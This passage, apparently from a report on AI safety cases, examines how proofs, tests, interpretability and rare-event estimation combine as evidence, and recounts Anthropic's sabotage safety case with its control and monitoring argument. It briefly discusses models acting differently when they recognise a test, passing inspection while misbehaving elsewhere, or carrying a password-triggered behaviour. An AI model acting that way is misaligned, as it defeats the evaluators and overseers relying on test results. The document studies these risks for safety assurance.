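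*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works through a similar case. One argument is a proof that a program has no faults, which is conclusive if the formal specification captures what the engineers wanted. The other is a set of tests, which gives 90% confidence if the tests represent real use. The engineers are 90% sure of each assumption, so the proof alone gives 90% confidence and the tests alone give 81%. With both, the confidence depends on how likely the two assumptions are to be false together.

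| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from proof and tests |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 98.1% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 90% |

(The first row is their own example, and the others follow from their formula.)

In the last row, the tests add nothing to the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood think it unreasonable to assume full independence, because engineers who learned that their tests misrepresented real use might well ask what else they had misunderstood, including the specification. They also cite a study of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light, which found overconfidence even though rivals around the world had checked each other's work for over a century.

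### A reactor with two shutdown systems

Multiplication is easier to defend in the case of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Experts couldn't agree that the primary system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because the plant's safety case could include a stronger reliability claim for the secondary system.

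Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out what such an arrangement justifies. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The whole system fails only if both channels fail, which can't happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Then

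probability that the system fails ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Engineers can multiply the probability that A fails on a demand by the probability that B is imperfect because B's imperfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. They can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels that both fail occasionally, because some demands are harder than others. When A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, which makes B more likely to fail too. Experiments have shown that engineers can't assume independent failures even when separate teams write the programs.

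The result holds only if B's perfection rules out failure on every demand and is a property of the whole channel, not of particular demands. The two channels should share almost no machinery. *p*B must be the probability that B is imperfect, not the probability that a proof about B is flawed, because a valid proof may start from a wrong specification. For the same reason, the probability that an explanation is wrong can't be used as *p*B, just as it couldn't be used as 1 − P.

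### Independent events, dependent beliefs

Multiplication also requires the assessor to know *p*A and *p*B, which no assessor does. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. One urn holds a ball for every demand the system might meet, black if A fails on that demand. The other holds a ball for every program B's developers might have written, black if the program is defective. Draws from the two urns are independent, but an assessor who can't see the proportions and draws a black ball from A's urn may conclude that the problem is hard and that B's urn also contains many black balls.

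For example, suppose an assessor thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If it is hard, A fails 19 times in 10,000 and B has a 19% chance. The overall chance that A fails on a demand and B is imperfect is the average of the two products, about 1.8 in 10,000. Multiplying the averages, 1 in 1,000 and 10%, gives 1 in 10,000, which is too low by almost half, even though the events are independent within each case.

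Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term, *C*, for the probability that something common to both channels defeats them, such as a misunderstood safety requirement:

probability that the system fails ≤ *C* + *P*A × *P*B

where *P*A and *P*B are the assessor's estimates. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for common causes. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000 plus 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 50,000. Improving both estimates to 1 in 10,000 shrinks the product to 1 in 100 million, but the bound stays at about 1 in 100,000 because *C* hasn't changed.

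They give an example of a common cause. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps couldn't send its commands, but the aircraft's logic still rated it the healthier of the two control computers. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer was programmed to discard its alarm unless both control computers had failed. A single mistake about what counted as a healthy computer had disabled both the control and the warning.

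### One model has no second channel

Unlike the reactor's secondary system, which can shut down the reactor if the primary system fails, an explanation of the assistant can't intervene. If the assistant starts to disclose somebody's address, the explanation won't stop it, however carefully researchers have checked it.

A closer parallel would be a simple filter outside the assistant that blocks any reply containing another customer's record. If the assistant alone disclosed data once in 1,000 requests and the filter had a 1% chance of being imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby's formula would give 1 in 100,000, plus *C*. *C* would have to cover mistakes that affect both, such as a database that lists the wrong owner for a record.

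Littlewood and Rushby also calculate a single program's failure rate by multiplying the probability that it is imperfect by its failure rate if it is imperfect. This is the fault-freeness model, with 1 − P as the first factor. But both factors describe the same program, so a developer who misunderstands the program can get both wrong. Whether two kinds of evidence about one model are separate therefore depends on the assessor's reasoning, and no way of engineering the model can guarantee that they are.

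### When more good news lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an assessor who combines two arguments, or "legs", to judge whether a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg is a successful formal verification of the program against its specification, and the other is a run of several thousand tests with no failures. The specification may be wrong, and the judge that decides whether the program passed each test may be faulty. Littlewood and Wright make the pessimistic assumptions that a program always passes verification against a wrong specification and that a faulty judge never reports a failure. They calculate the assessor's confidence in the claim for many combinations of prior beliefs.

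| Example | Verification alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge less likely to be wrong if specification is wrong | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
| Judge more likely to be wrong if specification is wrong | 88% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| Tests add almost nothing to verification | 67.018% | 70.759% | 67.025% |
| Verification undoes much of the gain from tests | 96.59% | 99.96% | 96.71% |

In the most favorable example, the second leg cuts the doubt from 12% to 4.5%, whereas multiplying the two legs' doubts would have given 1.4%. The example also depends on the unusual belief that a wrong specification makes a faulty judge less likely. If that link is reversed and everything else about the specification and judge stays the same, the paper's formulas give a doubt of about 9%.

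In the last example, an assessor is almost certain of the claim after 10,006 clean tests, but becomes much less certain after learning that the program has also passed verification. This assessor thinks perfect programs are rare, so the program has only about a 1% chance of passing if the specification is correct. If the specification is wrong, the program is certain to pass. Passing therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. The assessor also thinks a wrong specification usually comes with a faulty judge, so the clean tests lose much of their value too.

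Clean tests can reduce confidence even without a second leg. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run suggests that the judge is missing failures. (In this model, clean tests can't reduce confidence in a claim that the program never fails.) Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs needed for these results look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. But a similar suspicion would be reasonable when testing the assistant. If an automated grader finds no disclosures in 30,000 difficult requests, someone should check that the grader can recognize a disclosure.

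They found that a second argument can reduce confidence in a claim. They had expected it to work like a second channel in a system where either channel can prevent the accident. Adding a channel to such a system never makes that accident more likely. There is also no standard way to combine separate models of two arguments into one, because somebody has to specify how the arguments' assumptions are linked. The problem remains open for AI. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests calculating a ceiling on the confidence that each kind of evidence can support, but leaves open how to combine these ceilings.

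### How explanations and tests become entangled

An explanation and a test are most obviously linked when researchers find the explanation using the same prompts that later serve as tests. If they discover the assistant's ownership check by studying requests for addresses, testing more such requests won't reveal that order summaries bypass it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show how narrow an explanation can be. They wrote variants of four simple tasks, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones, and searched for a circuit in each variant separately. They then compared pairs of variants. Both circuits also accounted for the model's behavior on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one circuit did so in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

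However, different prompts don't always lead to different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports on 75 circuits from five small models, found with words of varying rarity. The circuits looked different but carried out the same computation, and in all but the smallest model, a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Varying word rarity changes a prompt less than a new sentence structure does, so researchers have to vary prompts in the ways that real use does to learn how far an explanation applies.

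An explanation can also match behavior because researchers adjusted it until it did. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for mappings between a network's internal signals and an algorithm's steps. A mapping succeeds if replacing a signal changes the output as the algorithm predicts. With flexible enough mappings, they got a perfect score on language models with random weights, which couldn't perform the task. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a mapping exists between any network and any algorithm. With such flexible mappings, a perfect match is as likely for a false explanation as for a true one, so by Bayes' theorem it should leave P unchanged. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this problem, but then the explanation depends on the assumption that the model stores information linearly.

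Finally, the explanation and the tests may rest on the same assumption about how the assistant will be used. If interpretability researchers and testers both work with short requests in English, neither group will learn how the assistant behaves in long conversations in Portuguese. Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem. If the assistant behaves differently when it recognizes a test, researchers who record its activations during tests learn only about the mechanism it uses in tests. Doubt about these shared assumptions belongs in Littlewood and Rushby's *C*, and testing more requests from the same source does not reduce it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about combining alignment techniques: if they all fail under the same conditions, they provide no more protection than one.

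### Counting the same requests twice

Suppose the company's researchers start with P = 0.5, based on the assistant's design. They then study 2,785 requests to work out how the assistant protects data and see no disclosures. Under the worst-case prior, this raises P to 0.78 and lowers the expected failure probability to 1 in 10,000.

The researchers now report P = 0.78 because their explanation fits everything they have seen. A second team starts from this figure and enters the same 2,785 requests as clean tests. The formula gives an expected failure probability of about 1 in 30,000. The assistant appears three times as safe as before, although nobody has sent it any new requests. Counting the same requests twice is an easy mistake to make when one team writes the explanation, another runs the tests, and the safety case records only their conclusions.

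Statisticians call this "double dipping" or "data snooping", and the usual remedy is to hold data back. The researchers could develop their explanation on half the requests, write down the final version, and leave the other half for the testers. The split loses no evidence in this calculation, because each clean request counts once whichever half it is in, but it leaves the researchers fewer examples for finding the mechanism. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) also warns that a different random split might have produced a different interpretation. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) adds that splitting makes an analysis harder to replicate and can weaken a statistical test. The company can avoid most of these problems for a chat assistant by generating new requests, but it may have to accept them for agents, which are slower to test.

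Holding data back also helps catch explanations that score well for the wrong reasons. A standard measure of a circuit is its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the whole model's output when researchers replace the signals from all other parts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate prompts to find circuits, score their faithfulness and test them. When they compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the final test in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Researchers who relied on faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse circuit in those pairs.

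But held-back requests from the same source have the same gaps as the rest. To get separate evidence about conditions of use, the company would have to hold back whole categories, such as family accounts or conversations in other languages, and check whether the explanation correctly predicts what happens there. It could also keep the two teams apart, as in the safety arguments Bloomfield and Littlewood mention, where teams of analysts who don't communicate work from the same evidence. This guards against one team's mistakes, but not against a false belief that both teams hold.

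### Why Anthropic gave up its three pillars

In a November 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman described how Anthropic had hoped to combine three largely independent arguments about the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Capability evidence would show that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage. Alignment evidence, possibly including interpretability, would show that it didn't intend to. Control evidence would show that people would notice and intervene if it tried. If each argument had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 1,000.

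For that calculation, each argument has to hold even when the others fail, and Bowman said that this didn't quite work for current models. The capability argument has to assume that nobody is monitoring the model, and without monitoring, models can already "do a lot of quite scary things". The alignment argument almost worked, because Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but Bowman couldn't rule out rare cases in which an unusual context makes a model act out of character. No leading developer had all the infrastructure needed for the control argument. Anthropic abandoned the plan because the separate arguments were too weak, not because anyone had measured how strongly the doubts about them were linked.

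The company described nine representative pathways to catastrophe and collected a few dozen smaller claims, then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway explaining how the relevant claims kept the risk low. A monitoring system and a finding about alignment can together show that a pathway's risk is low when neither could alone. But several pathways may depend on the same claim, so the arguments about them are no longer separate. Bowman mentioned a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to be critical to two or three of the nine pathways.

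## Can an explanation be turned into a guarantee or estimate that replaces tests?

If an explanation yielded a failure rate by itself, a developer would not need to work out how much the explanation overlaps with a set of tests. Researchers have tried to calculate such rates from a network's weights, either by proving a limit on how often the network fails or by estimating the rate without proof. Either method could in principle expose a model that behaves well only in tests, because it covers the conditions of use directly and doesn't require the model to fail during testing.

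### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights.

There are about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can prove how accurate a network is by trying them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of lists. This brute-force proof needs no mechanistic explanation, but it was feasible only for lists of up to four numbers. Each extra number multiplies the count by 64, and nobody could try every request a customer might type to the assistant.

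To shorten the proof, the team first worked out how the networks find the largest number. Each network has an attention head, a part that sets how much influence each number in the list has and copies the numbers into the output in that proportion. A number has about 3.4 times as much influence as a number one smaller. In the list 12, 50, 7, 31, practically all of the influence belongs to 50. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, only about 53% does, which leaves less room for error.

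Because the head averages its inputs in this way, Gross and colleagues could prove that the network must get a list right if it gets a set of simpler lists right. These are all the lists that draw on the same numbers but contain at most one value besides the largest and the last. The computer then has to check at most a few hundred thousand cases, and it can reuse intermediate results between them. The shortest proofs also use the finding that a number's influence depends almost entirely on its size. They group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for the group.

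| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, but add up worst cases more crudely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The team tried 102 versions of the proof and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

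### What the guarantee is worth

A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% means that the network fails on at most 4.7% of lists, but its actual failure rate is about 0.08%, nearly 60 times lower. If the network passes on 63 random lists, a tester can be 95% confident of the same 4.7% limit, and a typical network from the study would pass this test 95% of the time. For these networks, the explanation saves a huge amount of computation compared with trying every list, but hardly any compared with testing random lists.

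The proof has two advantages over the Bayesian use of an explanation. First, a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. The proof assumes the worst possible effect wherever the network departs from the explanation, so a poor explanation only weakens the limit. Second, the assessor doesn't have to judge how likely the explanation is to be right, which was the hardest part of setting P.

Second, the proof can be reused after retraining. It combines a mathematical argument that holds for any weights with a computation on a particular network's weights. After an update, the developer only has to repeat the computation, as Gross and colleagues did for all 151 networks. The guarantee will still be true if the new version works differently, though it will be weak.

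### Why small errors add up

No explanation of a trained network is exact. Some of what the weights do looks like noise, and researchers can't say how the noise in different parts of the network combines, so a proof has to allow for the most harmful combination.

Suppose 10,000 small unexplained effects each shift the network's output by 0.001, up or down, and a shift of 1 would change the answer. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the total is around 0.1, so the network is practically never wrong. But if nobody can prove that the directions are random, the proof must allow for all of them pointing the same way. The total could then be 10, so the proof can't guarantee the answer even though the network works. Additional layers make this worse. If the worst-case error doubled at each layer, it would grow about a trillionfold over 40 layers.

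Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. The calculation of a number's influence multiplies several matrices together. The error was small when they simplified the product as a whole. Simplifying each matrix separately takes less compute, but it made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks.

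They also tested the approach on 604 more networks with lists of other lengths. But all of their networks lack the MLP layers that contain much of a language model's weights, and even a small language model with a billion weights is more than 100,000 times larger. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations found by other means. An accurate and simple explanation should give a tight limit and a short proof. Grading explanations may be the more realistic use for now, since it doesn't require a limit tight enough for a safety claim.

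For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made such estimates its main project.

### An event with a probability of one in a billion

Suppose the assistant discloses somebody's data once in a billion requests. If testers run a million random requests, they will see no disclosure 99.9% of the time and estimate a rate of zero. In nearly all the remaining cases they will see one and estimate a rate of 1 in a million, which is a thousand times too high. When the true probability is *p*, an estimate from *N* requests has a typical relative error of about

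1/√(*Np*)

For an error of 10%, *Np* has to be 100, so the testers need 100 billion requests. At one per second, that takes about 3,200 years.

Now suppose researchers know from the network's structure that a disclosure happens only when three separate internal checks fail at once. Each check fails on 1 request in 1,000, independently of the others, and the researchers can see each failure in the activations. In 100,000 requests they would see each check fail about 100 times, enough to measure each rate to within about 10%. Multiplying the three rates gives 1 in a billion, with an error of about 17%. To get the same accuracy by counting disclosures, they would need about 33 billion requests. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which three conditions each have a probability of one in a million and three million samples can replace about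 10¹⁸.

The reduction in testing depends entirely on knowing that the failures are independent. Suppose one request in 10 million is of a kind that defeats all three checks. The true rate of disclosure is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the estimate. The measured failure rates of the individual checks would hardly change, and a test of 100,000 requests would have only a 1% chance of including such a request. This is the common-cause problem that Littlewood and Rushby's term *C* represents, except that here the independence claim is about parts of a single network.

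### The aim of matching sampling

ARC aims to develop a general method for making such estimates. It calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure, without assuming that untried inputs resemble those already tried. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1 for its average output. A mechanistic method may count those hundred outputs, but any estimate for the remaining inputs must have a structural justification. This restriction is meant to prevent a model from passing inspection by behaving well on the inputs inspectors happen to try.

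ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network's own description, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC aims only to match sampling across all networks because some features of a network are effectively random and can only be learned by checking cases one by one. It expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

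The first version of the principle had a loophole, because an "explanation" could just state the average output. The revised version requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network, so memorizing one answer doesn't help.

Unlike the explanations interpretability researchers usually look for, ARC expects these to be as large as the network itself and possibly just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read them. ARC also doesn't require the algorithm to be able to verify them, so a wrong explanation could produce a wrong estimate, whereas in a compact proof it could only loosen the limit. ARC instead wants to show that the whole procedure, including the search for the explanation, is accurate on average over the randomness of training.

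### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt at this with trained language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave three small models, with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each kind they picked 256 tokens (words or parts of words) that a model would choose as its next output with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They established the true probabilities by running each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. The methods they tested could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce any of the tokens.

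Two methods beat ordinary sampling. The most successful was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare token likely, samples mostly from those, and then weights the results to correct for the skewed selection. The second method records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

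However, importance sampling is still testing, with better-chosen inputs, since it works only if the search finds an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Searching for an input that gives a particular hash is hopeless, but we can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only on a secret password would be equally hard to catch by searching.

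Before scoring each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton also adjusted them with a curve fitted to true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer who needs the estimate would not have the true probabilities. They scored the unadjusted estimates on the same models. Importance sampling often found no example of the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

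Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, generates new variants of them, and repeats until some produce it. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage, so nine stages that each pass one in ten give a probability of one in a billion. On average, the estimates were closer to the true probability than those of the recombination method, but their accuracy varied more from token to token, and some were far too low.

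Which method is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. Developers making a safety claim should probably prefer it too, since an underestimate could lead them to release a dangerous model.

All this work concerns a single token that follows random text. Wu and Hilton concede that this behavior is unrealistic, because a developer could easily filter out one forbidden token. A disclosure by the assistant could take many forms and might come only after a long conversation.

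### Beating sampling on untrained networks

ARC then turned to simpler networks, for which it could prove results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The networks are untrained, with random weights, and their inputs are drawn from a normal distribution.

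The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the weights change its mean, its variance and further statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. It does this without running any inputs through the network. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently precise estimates, their method needs less computing time than sampling to reach a given accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of units per layer). In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

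The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%. It still beat the alternatives down to almost 1 in 57 million. By the rule of three, 5,695 tests with no failures would only support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,900 on the failure rate.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has yet optimized it for real hardware, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. ARC has since held a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks. The second phase, which closed in October 2026, used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, with a computing budget per network equal to roughly 65,000 runs of that network,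 according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

### Trained networks are much harder

Random weights make the calculation manageable because the activations stay close to a normal distribution. Training can move the activations far from that distribution in ways the method doesn't track. *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows that the calculation becomes difficult even when the networks are tiny. The ones ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

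The smallest of these has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. ARC's researchers deduced from its weights that it divides the possible inputs into six regions. It is always right in four of them. In the other two, errors occur only because two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The company would like to replace tests of its assistant with this kind of calculation, at a similar failure rate.

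ARC could only roughly match the efficiency of sampling on a network with 32 parameters and lists of three numbers, and it has not done so on one with 432 parameters and lists of ten. Its researchers can say what five of the larger network's 16 units compute, such as the largest number so far, but most of the others are too densely connected to separate. They also have no way to account for the errors in their approximations. They would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

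The compact proofs covered networks almost 20 times larger, but ARC sets a harder standard. A guarantee of at least 95.3% accuracy for a network that is right 99.92% of the time is much further from the true figure than an estimate from a few dozen random tests.

### What a deployed model would require

Both approaches need a definition of failure that a computer can evaluate. "Outputs the wrong number" is easy to define, but "discloses another customer's data" is not, because the assistant might paraphrase an address or hint at it. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could judge the output. The calculation would then have to cover both models, and it would give the rate at which the second model labels replies as disclosures, which may differ from the rate of actual disclosures. Tests with automated graders have the same weakness, but people can at least read a sample of the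 replies.

The calculation also needs a description of the inputs. Gross and colleagues gave every list equal probability, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) mostly uses random numbers, but a company knows its customers' requests only from samples. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher proposes fitting a distribution to samples of real inputs and then calculating how the model behaves on that distribution. The researcher argues that training may have optimized the model to look good to its developers, but nobody has optimized customers' requests to do so. If the samples contain no family accounts, however, the calculated failure rate won't cover them. The researcher says that ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

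To replace the tests of the company's assistant with a proof, researchers would have to guarantee that at most 1 request in 10,000 leads to a disclosure, for a network with many layers and billions of weights. Unexplained errors in one layer already weakened the guarantee that Gross and colleagues could prove by several percentage points. Better explanations alone seem unlikely to be enough. Researchers would also need a way to prove that the remaining errors mostly cancel, or developers would have to build networks whose errors are easier to bound.

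An estimate could still be useful despite such errors, but the company would need to know how far to trust it. Suppose the method gives a failure rate of 1 in a million. To claim 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the company has to know that the method underestimates failure rates by a factor of more than 100 at most 5% of the time. To establish that with 95% confidence, it would have to try the method on 59 comparable networks with known failure rates and find no such underestimate. Rates this low can only be known by running an enormous number of tests. That testing might be worthwhile if many later models could benefit from it, but the company would have to do it before relying on the estimate.

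Outside evaluators may also be unable to produce the estimate themselves. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can practically learn more from its code than from its behavior, and a model's weights could in principle hide a mechanism in the same way. ARC therefore plans to record the model's structure as training creates it. A regulator who receives only the finished model would have to rely on the developer for the explanation.

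Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that researchers can't yet predict from GPT-5.6's internals how often it will solve simple mathematics problems, so they have to run it and count. He thinks good explanations of such models very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the models. He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

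## How often have explanations of circuits and small networks held up?

Until such calculations work on realistic models, an assessor has to set P by judgment, guided by how well earlier explanations have held up. That record is limited to a handful of published explanations that researchers later retested, most of them about tiny networks or a single small language model.

### Three explanations of the same networks

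There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects in a row, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Several teams have trained small networks to identify that single rearrangement when given the other two. The task offers unusually good conditions for explaining a network, because mathematicians thoroughly understand this set of rearrangements, which they call a group, and a computer can check all 14,400 possible inputs in about two seconds.

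A standard mathematical method represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers), so that multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks use this method, looking up the matrices for their two inputs, multiplying them, and comparing the product with each of the 120 possible answers.

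The team had four kinds of evidence for their explanation. Two patterns that it predicts accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The weights that read the inputs consisted almost entirely of the expected matrices. The team could recover the multiplied matrices from the hidden neurons. Deleting the parts that are essential under the explanation ruined the network's performance, while deleting the rest did no harm. They found similar results for seven groups and two network designs.

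In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They concluded that the neurons sort rearrangements into families called cosets, such as all those that put object 1 in fifth place. A typical neuron is active only when the answer lies outside one family. Twenty-five such signals are enough to identify the answer.

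They tested this by removing every neuron that didn't fit the pattern, which left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. If the explanation is right, reversing the sign of the signals from one input should also ruin the calculation, while reversing both should make no difference. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed one and stayed at 100% when they reversed both.

The original observations were largely sound, but most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits the new explanation. For example, counting how many families two rearrangements share gives scores that correlate with the ones Chughtai and colleagues had predicted.

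A third team used the compact-proof method of Gross and colleagues to turn explanations into guaranteed minimum accuracies. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks, all of which get every input right. The coset explanation guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. The matrix explanation couldn't supply a useful guarantee either, because it treats the multiplication step as a black box.

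Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. In all of Wu and colleagues' networks, each neuron drew on a single type of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and responded in the same way to every member of a family, as Stander and colleagues had said. But neither explanation specified how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

In the third explanation, a network stores a small set of points, for example five evenly spaced ones, and each rearrangement of the objects shuffles the points among themselves. The neurons compare the points in pairs. The score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the correct answer, whatever the two inputs were. A computer can therefore check an idealized version of the network on one input and calculate how far the real network departs from it. The explanation also shows why networks prefer one of two equally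 large types of matrix, a puzzle from the first paper. The preferred type needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

Even this explanation covers only about half of the networks. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed only 0% for roughly half. The team inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation in one of two identifiable ways. For the other 55, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%.

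A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be needlessly pessimistic. But the team also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true and got results in the same direction as before, so passing those tests should hardly raise P.

The dispute was about how the networks work, not how they behave. A safety case based on either early explanation would have correctly concluded that the networks get the right answer, but its reasons would have been partly wrong. This matters little for a task with 14,400 inputs, because a computer can check them all. It matters more for the company's assistant, because nobody has seen its future requests, and a prediction of how it will handle them is only as reliable as the reasons behind it.

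### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification. Given "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Ann". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, ranks the right name above the other in 99.3% of such sentences.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third class copies the remaining name into the output. When the researchers fed a copying head the internal signal for a name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

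They also found backup heads that take over when the copying heads are disabled, and heads that make the right answer less likely. Because of the backups, testing an explanation by deleting parts can be misleading, since the deletion can bring a different mechanism into use.

Wang and colleagues didn't claim to have explained everything. Their circuit did much better than a simpler alternative on tests of completeness, but failed the hardest ones. They also studied only attention heads, although the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are disabled. Their explanation covers how the model usually succeeds, but a safety claim would be about the failures, and in about one in 140 sentences the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

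*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in calculating a circuit's faithfulness, including whether to disable whole heads or single connections, and whether to replace a signal with zero, an average, or the signal from another sentence. No two of the seven well-known studies it compares made the same choices.

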